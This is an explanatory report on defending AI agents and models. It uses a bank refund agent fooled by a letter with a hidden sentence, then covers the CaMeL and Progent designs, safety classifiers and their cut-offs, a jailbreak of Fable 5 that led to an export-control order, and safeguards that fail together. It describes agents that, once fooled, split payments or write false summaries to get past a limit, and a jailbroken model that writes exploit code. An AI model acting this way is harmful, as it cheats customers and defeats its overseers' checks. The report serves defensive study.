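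People who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit this by wearing reviewers down or by getting an agent to write harmless-looking summaries. Lowering the bank's limit from £100 to £20 would send far more refunds to employees for approval, and they might then check each one less carefully. Microsoft has argued for asking people only about actions that are uncertain or have a large effect.

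Logs let the bank find out why a refund went wrong and search for other letters with the same hidden sentence, but they do not stop the refund as it happens. A useful log records what the agent read, which tools it called and with what values, and what happened, in a form that nobody can quietly alter. It will also contain customers' details, so the bank has to protect it.

A shut-off can stop an agent in the middle of a task. Casper and Mindermann advise agent developers to build the shut-off outside the agent's reasoning loop, so that it works whatever the model outputs. Switching off the agent doesn't reverse payments it has already made, so the bank also needs a way to reverse them.

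### Separating the reader from the payment tool

A more ambitious design keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that can act. The programmer Simon Willison proposed it for large language models (LLMs) in 2023 and called it the "dual-LLM pattern". *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) explains that a privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text directly. A quarantined model reads that text and returns values such as a date or a name, but can't call any tools.

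This stops hidden text from adding steps to the plan, but the text can still corrupt the values. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an instruction that alters a recipient's address. The plan remains "send the document to the address in the letter", but the document goes to the attacker.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds protection for the values. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

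1. The privileged model reads the user's trusted request and writes a short program that sets out every step.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It asks the quarantined model to read untrusted text where the program requires this.
3. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy looks at the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

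In this design, even if the letter completely fools the model, the payment is not redirected, provided the policy forbids payments to an address taken from a letter. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) classes this design as an architectural defence, in contrast to heuristics such as spotlighting.

The bank could not use CaMeL unchanged, because CaMeL trusts the user's request, and the bank's user is the customer, who may be the attacker. The bank would have to write the plan itself: find the charge the customer mentions, check the refund rules, and return the amount on the bank's own record. The quarantined model would read the letter only to identify the charge. An instruction to pay £5,000 would have no effect, because the plan takes no amount from the letter.

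This works for refunds because they follow a routine, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that many tasks do not. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it mentions to a calendar, outside text has to influence what the agent does. Current systems handle such cases by asking the user to approve the action, which brings back approval fatigue.

CaMeL's designers showed that it can also leak information indirectly, for instance when an attacker causes errors that depend on a secret value. Garby adds that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine those exceptions most closely.

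### What the protection costs

The usual test for such designs is AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with 629 attack cases. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens of text, which raises the cost of running it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects the loss of usefulness to shrink as models get better at writing code and planning.

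Narisetty and colleagues ran their own tests of Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about the tool and the values passed to it. Software enforces the rules, but a language model writes them and can update them during a task. They used a small open-weight model on three groups of tasks, and repeated everything three times. Averaged over the groups, the results show a clear trade-off: successful attacks fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and completed tasks fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. The separate results are more informative:

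| Task group | Attacks that succeeded, without and with Progent | Tasks completed under attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% → 1.9% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% → 10.8% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% → 0.0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |

In the banking tasks, Progent stopped nine in ten of the attacks that had succeeded without it, without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. In the email and calendar tasks, most of which only involved reading and summarising, it halved the agent's usefulness and prevented no attacks, because the model had ignored every hidden instruction even without it. This suggests that a company should measure how much such a control reduces usefulness on its own tasks before accepting or rejecting it.

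The researchers also attacked the model that updates Progent's rules. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, no more than the ordinary attack. They caution that it may have been weak, and they did not try the strongest known methods. The team also sells security tools built on the same principle. The protected agent made about 15 times as many calls to a language model, which would matter to a bank with millions of customers.

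Other designs reportedly reduce usefulness much less. *AgentVisor* (2026) describes a trusted component that inspects every tool call and gives the agent one chance to correct each rejected call. Attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time, and usefulness fell by 1.45% on average.

Limits can make an agent more useful. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, built an agent for business software in which every permitted action has a fixed form, with required fields, permission checks and, for sensitive actions, a confirmation step. It completed 23 of 25 tasks with no unsafe actions. With several safety layers switched off, it completed only 17. When the full system rejected a request, it returned a message stating exactly what was missing, so the model could correct the request. Without those messages, the model retried blindly or reported a success that had not happened.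 The sample is small, and Sohail and Haider were testing their own system.

In two of Sohail and Haider's trials, the agent with fewer safety layers changed the wrong record. The user had permission to change it and the request was in the correct form, so every permission check passed. At the bank, the agent might refund £40 to the wrong one of a customer's two business accounts. Their full system asks the user which record they mean when more than one matches.

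### One letter, layer by layer

If the bank used all of these controls, each would have different information about the letter and a different chance to stop the £5,000 refund.

| Layer | What it has to work with | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering and unlearning | Only the training text or the finished model | Nothing, since the model needs to understand refunds |
| Feedback and adversarial training | The whole letter, including the hidden sentence | Make the model likely to ignore the sentence |
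| Input classifier | The text extracted from the letter | Block the letter if it resembles known attacks |
| Separate reader | The letter, but no tools | Pass on which charge the customer means, and nothing else |
| Permissions | The agent's credentials | Keep the agent out of other customers' accounts |
| £100 check | The amount and any record of approval | Reject the refund |
| Employee | Whatever the approval screen shows | Refuse, or approve by mistake |
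| Log and shut-off | A record of each action | Help the bank find similar letters and stop the agent |

Most of the time, the model would ignore the hidden sentence and refund £40. Suppose instead that it follows it, and that the bank hasn't built the separate reader. The agent sends the payment software a request for £5,000, and the check rejects it.

The agent receives an error message and may look for another way to finish what it now treats as its task. It could try several smaller refunds, which only a limit on the daily total would stop. It could also send the case to an employee with a summary, written by the model that the letter has just fooled, saying that a customer is owed £5,000. An employee who sees only the summary may well approve the refund, while one who sees the £40 charge on the bank's own record probably won't. The approval screen should therefore take its facts from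 the bank's records and not from the agent.

### Wrong advice that sounds right

Suppose another customer asks how long they have to dispute a card payment. The bank's rules allow 60 days, but the agent replies, politely and clearly, that they have 120. The customer waits three months and loses the claim.

The agent did not call a tool to give this answer, so the permissions, the sandbox and the payment check had nothing to act on. The question was harmless, and a classifier for dangerous or abusive text would not flag the answer. The log contains the mistake, but only someone who knows the rule would recognise it. An attacker could cause the same harm by planting a false document where the agent looks things up. Narisetty and colleagues warn that limits on actions do not stop attacks like this, and CaMeL's stated aims exclude them.

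Some harmful advice is even harder to detect because no single sentence is wrong. Ramnauth and colleagues, who built conversational systems for autism therapy at home and for calming conflicts in schools, found that problems often build up gradually. For example, an agent might give a customer in debt a dozen reasonable replies while moving from explaining fees to recommending another loan. In their design, a second model, the observer, follows the whole conversation and can block or redirect the next reply. They do not claim an absolute guarantee, because it is hard to write a program that tests rules such as "be empathetic".

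The bank can check each answer against its own documents, as SAFESHIELD does, though a model may also make mistakes in that comparison. For facts such as deadlines and fees, it can have ordinary software, instead of the model, insert the correct figure from a database. That would have prevented the mistake about the 60 days. Inserting figures would not help a customer who asks whether to pay off a credit card before a car loan, because the answer depends on the customer's circumstances and the bank can't write it in advance. For questions like that, the bank has to rely on how well the developer trained the model, or pass the customer to an employee.

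## How does a written policy become a working safeguard?

The bank's £100 limit was easy to turn into software because the rule was already a number. Many policies are vaguer. A developer may forbid its model from helping anyone attack computer systems, but a security engineer looking for weak points in the bank's payment software may type much the same words as a thief. To turn such a policy into a control, people must make judgements that the policy leaves open.

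For the most capable models, the process starts with a frontier safety framework. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a framework. The first three steps below follow the outline in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the industry group Frontier Model Forum. The remaining steps are required if the developer chooses a classifier as its safeguard.

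1. The developer sets a capability threshold, a description of an ability that would make a model dangerous without extra protection.
2. Researchers test how close a new model comes to it.
3. Managers decide which safeguards the result calls for.
4. Policy staff write a rulebook that sorts requests into those to block and those to allow.
5. Engineers train a classifier on examples of both.
6. Somebody chooses the cut-off, which is how suspicious a request must look before the system blocks it.
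7. Staff monitor attacks and false alarms after release, and use what they learn to change the rulebook, the classifier or the cut-off.

Anthropic has published details of all these steps for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. The two products have the same weights, but Fable 5 is for the general public and has extra safeguards. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations, starting with members of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software.

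### From a threshold to a decision

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons. For cyberattacks, a Tier 1 model gives useful help with known techniques but still needs people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new methods.

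No single score shows whether a model has crossed one of these lines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the exercise that gave the strongest sign of CB-2 abilities. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the teams had a biologist who specialised in plant disease, and two of the other three teams beat all of them. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

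Six teams is a small sample, and other tests showed weaknesses in the model, which rarely produced original ideas and sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It treated the model as having reached CB-1. Under Anthropic's process, staff experts write up such findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination.

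In a cybersecurity test without its safeguards, the model wrote a full working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of 250 attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable public model, did so in 8.8%. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences. Anthropic still placed the new model in Tier 1.

Anthropic added new safeguards in both areas even though the model had crossed neither of the higher thresholds. The framework therefore set a minimum, and managers decided how far to go beyond it. The bank could not have predicted from the framework which requests Fable 5 would block, and Anthropic could probably drop the extra safeguards later without breaking its own rules.

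### From a rule to a classifier

Anthropic later published the cybersecurity rules that its classifiers are meant to apply. The rules have four categories because much security work is "dual use", meaning it helps both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a water or power supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits; testing payment networks for weaknesses | Block for now |
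| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging; fixing known flaws; analysing logs | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

The bank's own security testers fall into the high-risk row. They differ from criminals in who they are and whether the bank has authorised the work, and a classifier that reads only the conversation can't check either. Anthropic therefore says it will block such requests until it has better ways to limit them to people it trusts. Mythos 5 is one way to do that, because Anthropic vets the organisation instead of judging each request.

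The classifier follows the two-stage design of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with a probe in front of a larger classifier. To train the system, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks written by automated red-teaming software. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

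When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, and the user receives a notice. The new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, and some work on building frontier models. Anthropic reported at launch that this fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

A fallback is less annoying than a refusal, but not every customer gets one automatically. If the bank connects its own software to Fable 5 through the standard programming interface, a flagged request fails and returns a reason. The bank's engineers have to turn on the fallback or write their own. Otherwise, a customer whose harmless question triggers the classifier may get no answer.

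Anthropic and outside testers attacked the cyber safeguards before the launch. In one test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns with the model and could go back and retry after each block. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak, though they did find two jailbreaks that each worked for one task.

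The competition may have tested the safeguards less severely than a real attacker would. Participants attacked Opus 4.8, protected by similar classifiers, rather than Fable 5 itself, and they could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block. The UK AI Security Institute made more progress. Within hours, its testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions. After about two more days, it sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task, but they could not yet reliably complete a whole one. Anthropic said at the launch that universal jailbreaks were probably impossible to rule out, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely.

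### Choosing the cut-off

The choice of cut-off matters because even an accurate classifier can flag far more harmless sessions than malicious ones. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 sessions with a model are malicious, and the classifier detects 99% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would catch 99 malicious sessions but also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 100 flagged sessions would be malicious.

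Engineers can make the same classifier looser or stricter by moving the cut-off. The results might look like this:

| Cut-off | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Malicious sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | 99 | About 10,000 |
| Stricter | 99.9% | 5% | 99.9 on average | About 50,000 |

Moving from the looser cut-off to the middle one catches nine more malicious sessions and flags about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each extra malicious one caught. Moving from the middle cut-off to the stricter one catches an average of 0.9 more malicious sessions and flags about 40,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 44,000 for each extra malicious one caught.

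Engineers can measure these rates, but the cut-off is a policy choice, even if an engineer sets it. Someone has to judge whether catching one more malicious session is worth disturbing 44,000 harmless ones, given what the malicious user could do and how much a false alarm disrupts everyone else. Disturbing even 1,000 harmless sessions is far too many if the aim is to stop rude poems, but 44,000 may be acceptable if a missed session could help somebody make a biological weapon, especially if the people affected still get an answer from a slightly weaker model.

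Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin makes harmful requests less likely to slip through. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a weak jailbreak may unlock only requests inside the margin, not the dangerous ones beyond it.

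This protection also affected many harmless users. A fallback rate just under 5% would mean almost 50,000 fallbacks in a million sessions, and nearly all of those sessions were harmless unless malicious use is far more common than in the example. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The company's stated reason was that more precise classifiers would have taken longer to build. That reason was also commercial, because using less precise ones let Anthropic start selling Fable 5 sooner.

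### Monitoring after release

A classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread across many. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability for 30 days, even when customers use the models through another company's cloud service. It uses these records to look for new jailbreaks and false alarms. It has promised not to train new models on them, to log every time an employee views them, and to delete them after the 30 days in almost all cases.

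This would mean that another company held the bank's customers' messages for a month. The bank's privacy staff would have to approve that before its engineers could move the refund agent to Fable 5. A safeguard against cyberattacks can thus create a new policy question even for a company that uses the model only to answer questions about fees.

Users also help to find false alarms, but only if they know that a safeguard has acted. Anthropic first planned to hide one safeguard from users. It would have altered their requests or steered the model in a narrow set of cases where they sought help with building frontier models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called this a serious mistake and wrote that Anthropic fixed it within 48 hours, after a strong negative reaction. These requests now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like the others.

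### The export-control order of June 2026

Three days after the launch, a report of a jailbreak led the US government to stop Anthropic from offering both products to foreigners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

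Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both products down, without explaining the threat in detail. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a formal order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The order used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology to other countries.

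Under the order, Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either product, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and users lost Fable 5 at about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available. If the bank had already moved its refund agent to Fable 5, the agent would have stopped working that evening unless the bank's engineers had prepared a switch to another model.

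Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Talks stalled on Tuesday 16 June, but by Thursday the two sides were reportedly working on a deal. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

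Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't show how well it would stop a new one. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so Anthropic again accepted more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

### What the two sides disagreed about

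Anthropic called the flaws minor and previously known in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the order, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Its later tests supported this. Several less capable models identified the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code exploiting one of them. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but argued that if every company had to withdraw a product over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

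Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the model had given the kind of help defenders need, as it was supposed to. In a blog post of 16 June, the programmer Simon Willison worried that officials without technical knowledge now seemed ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code.

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the model, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). One official told Axios that no other company's models had reached Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

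Officials already had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The two sides had also disagreed over access to an earlier Mythos model. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Vetting who gets access is also a safeguard, and part of the government's concern was how Anthropic had used it.

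The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* notes that the safeguards were supposed to block the type of use Amazon found. Anthropic did not really dispute this, but called the behaviour a borderline case inside the safety margin, which its classifiers were set to block as a precaution. So the control failed to block a use it was meant to block, but according to Anthropic's evidence, attackers gained nothing they could not get from other models.

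That defence is stronger for finding the flaws than for exploiting one. Anthropic's published rulebook classes finding flaws that other tools can find as low-risk and developing exploits as high-risk. An official could also reply that a way past the classifier on a small task may lead to a way past it on a dangerous task. The UK AI Security Institute had started with single answers before launch and moved on to longer tasks within days. Neither argument shows that Amazon's technique would have led any further.

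Press accounts suggest officials first wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Security experts say no developer knows how to build these. Researchers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested both the old and the new classifiers and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued the order.

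Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied the order was based on a phone call and said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked who had done the analysis, he named CAISI. His account and Anthropic's could both be true if CAISI had found that the model was dangerous without safeguards but that its safeguards were strong. The government has not published its evaluation.

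Lawyers raised other objections to the Commerce Department's order. Export-control experts told Reuters that customers generally use AI models remotely, and that the regulations do not cover remote use. A Harvard Law Review essay points out that the department cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) adds that the department regularly sends companies private letters about exports of computer chips, but had never sent one with such broad effect.

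The government did not publish its reasons, so other developers could not tell how serious a jailbreak had to be before they might receive a similar order. An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary arrangement for developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the arrangement.

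### A scale for rating jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government had no shared way of describing how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are only informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

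- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** on how many kinds of task or target does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

Reviewers may raise the level set by the total, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and record the jailbreak as CJS-0.

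Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw and attackers would gain nothing from the model's help.

According to Anthropic's account of the June episode, other models could do everything Amazon's jailbreak unlocked, so it would also rate CJS-0 no matter how easy it was to copy. Officials who doubted that account would have had to show what the jailbreak unlocked that other models couldn't do, which is a more precise question than whether the safeguards were good enough.

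However, each time one developer releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models become less serious on this scale, so all the developers could become more permissive together while their scores stayed low. A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own product also has a reason to rate them low, so the scores will be more useful to a government if outsiders can check them.

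Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that criminals are using to cripple banks or power grids. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock and has opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks.

### Rewriting the biology rules

The biology classifier had the opposite problem. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it could not yet reliably identify the dangerous ones. Mowshowitz called the range of questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad. People trying to understand a blood test or revise for a biology exam could be switched to Opus 4.8.

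*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published by Anthropic on 7 August 2026, describes how staff rewrote the classifier's rules instead of loosening its cut-off. These rules are called a "constitution" but are separate from the constitution used to train Claude. Staff spelled out harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

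In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the hypothetical classifier above cut its false alarms by the same proportion without missing any more malicious sessions, it would still catch 99 of them but flag about 1,500 harmless sessions instead of 10,000. Moving the cut-off could not do that, because it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic's classifier did as well, because the company gave a percentage for the fall in fallbacks but said only that the new classifier would "generally" still trigger on harmful and dual-use requests.

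Professional biologists gained less from the change. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Opus 5, because the same work can lead to a medicine or a weapon. A vaccine researcher may have to grow the pathogen the vaccine is meant to stop. As with the bank's security testers, Anthropic can't establish who is asking through better rules for reading requests, so it plans to vet such researchers before giving them access.

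False alarms also cost Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of these interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By September, Anthropic was telling some users to expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

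The developer returns to the first step with each new model. After testing the successor, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again concluded that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and again said it was not certain. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

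## How much protection do stacked safeguards give?

Anthropic surrounds Fable 5 with several safeguards so that if one misses an attack, another may stop it. Engineers call this defence in depth. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues draw it as a row of Swiss cheese slices, where each slice is a layer of protection and each hole is a weakness. An attack does harm only if it gets through a hole in every slice. Their four slices are the model's training, the controls in the product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to resist and recover from harm.

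*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts this approach with the search for one extremely dependable safety technique, and argues for layers because no known technique is that dependable. That is a good reason to have several layers, but the bank can't tell from it how much safer each one makes its agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

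Suppose the bank has three layers between a malicious letter and a wrong refund, and each layer misses 10% of attacks. If the layers are independent, meaning that one layer's miss doesn't affect whether the others miss, their miss rates multiply: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, so about 10 of every 10,000 malicious letters get through.

Now suppose that 5% of the letters use a trick that defeats all three layers. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so testing the layers one at a time would give the bank the same results as before. But all 500 letters that use the trick get through. Each layer misses about 5.3% of the other 9,500, and only one or two of those 9,500 get past all three. In total, about 501 letters succeed, roughly 50 times the previous 10.

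In general, let *c* be the share of attacks that defeat every layer, and let *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ be the layers' miss rates for the remaining attacks, which they miss independently. The share that gets through is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃

In the example, this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5%, and nearly all of it comes from *c*. A fourth layer that the same trick also gets past would reduce the 501 successful letters to 500. A fourth layer that misses 10% of all letters, whether or not they use the trick, would reduce them to about 50.

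### Failures with a common cause

Safety engineers call the trick in this example a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. A flood can stop both a pump and the spare pump beside it. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, warns that even a rare common cause can account for most cases in which two barriers both fail, if each barrier seldom fails on its own. Two barriers are less likely to fail together if they measure different things, use different technology or have separate power supplies.

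Programs written separately can still share faults. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a missile-defence program from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429. Many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. AI safeguards could also fail together in this way. If a developer's rulebook leaves out a type of attack, every classifier trained on it may miss that type.

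Safeguards that share some failures can still be worth combining. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs.

McDermid and colleagues see two likely reasons for AI safeguards to fail together. Two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. If a company adapts one base model to do the work and to check it, a weakness in the base model may affect both versions. The researchers are especially doubtful of safety arguments that rely on one AI system to show that another is safe.

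*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this worry to companies that use AI models to write, defend and attack their software. It cites evidence that as models become more capable, their errors become more correlated, and that a model acting as a judge favours models like itself. If so, a bank that upgrades the model in every layer could make each layer more accurate but also make the layers more likely to fail together.

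### Measuring layers separately and together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards for AI agents miss the same dangerous actions. The test used 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block. One safeguard was a list of 174 rules that matched patterns in the action's text without using AI. The other four were AI models, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, acting as judges. Each safeguard assessed every action separately, so Yang could count how many dangerous actions any combination would miss.

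| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge came close to the ideal of failing independently, but the two judges, both Claude models, missed almost five times as many of the same actions as independent judges would have. Yang also paired judges from different companies, including one from DeepSeek, and their misses overlapped about as much.

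Yang compared combinations by calculating how many independent layers would give the same protection. Any two of the four main judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. By the same measure, the bank's three layers with the shared trick are equivalent to only 1.3.

A layer's accuracy when used alone was a poor guide to how much it added to the stack. Yang added cloud computing rules to the rule list, which cut the list's misses by 20%. But the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

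GPT-5.5 often referred an action to a person instead of deciding. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. A bank with nobody to handle referrals should plan for the higher figure.

The reason the judges overlap is less clear. Some dangerous actions may be hard for any judge to recognise. Yang estimated that this explains 32% to 62% of the excess, depending on the method, and could not identify the cause of the rest.

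The result for rules and judges is encouraging but limited. Nobody in the test tried to beat both at once, and Yang warns that someone who had read the rules could word a dangerous action to avoid them all. On one set of unfamiliar actions, the rules missed 53%. On data from another research team, combinations of rules and a judge fell about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

The bank's £100 check should be even less likely than a list of text rules to fail when the model does, because it reads only an amount and a record of approval, while text rules read much the same words as an AI judge. Yang didn't test this kind of control, so this is an inference from how the check works. The check can still share a weakness with the model, as the table shows.

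| Pair | What could defeat both | How likely they are to fail together |
|---|---|---|
| An agent and a classifier built on the same base model | Wording that the base model misreads | Probably very likely |
| AI judges from two companies | A dangerous action that looks routine | Likely, in Yang's tests |
| Text rules and an AI judge | An unfamiliar action with harmless-looking text | Less likely, but it varied between data sets |
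| A model's trained refusal and the £100 check | A convincing false claim for £90 | Unlikely for large refunds; the check does not stop small ones |
| An agent and an employee who approves its refunds | A false summary written by the agent | Likely, unless the employee sees the bank's own records |

### Attacking a whole stack

Safeguards face a harder test when the attacker studies them. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven layers of safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, older open-weight model. Their attack software used information about which safeguards were in place and kept changing the wording surrounding each of 100 harmful requests to get past them. They ran the whole attack three times.

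One of the seven layers was a guard model, a separate classifier that checked requests and answers. The other six included filters for odd-looking text, detectors that read the model's internal activity, and a safety reminder in the system prompt.

| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Guard model only | 3% |
| All seven layers | 2% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 57% |
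| The best of those six, by itself | 65% |

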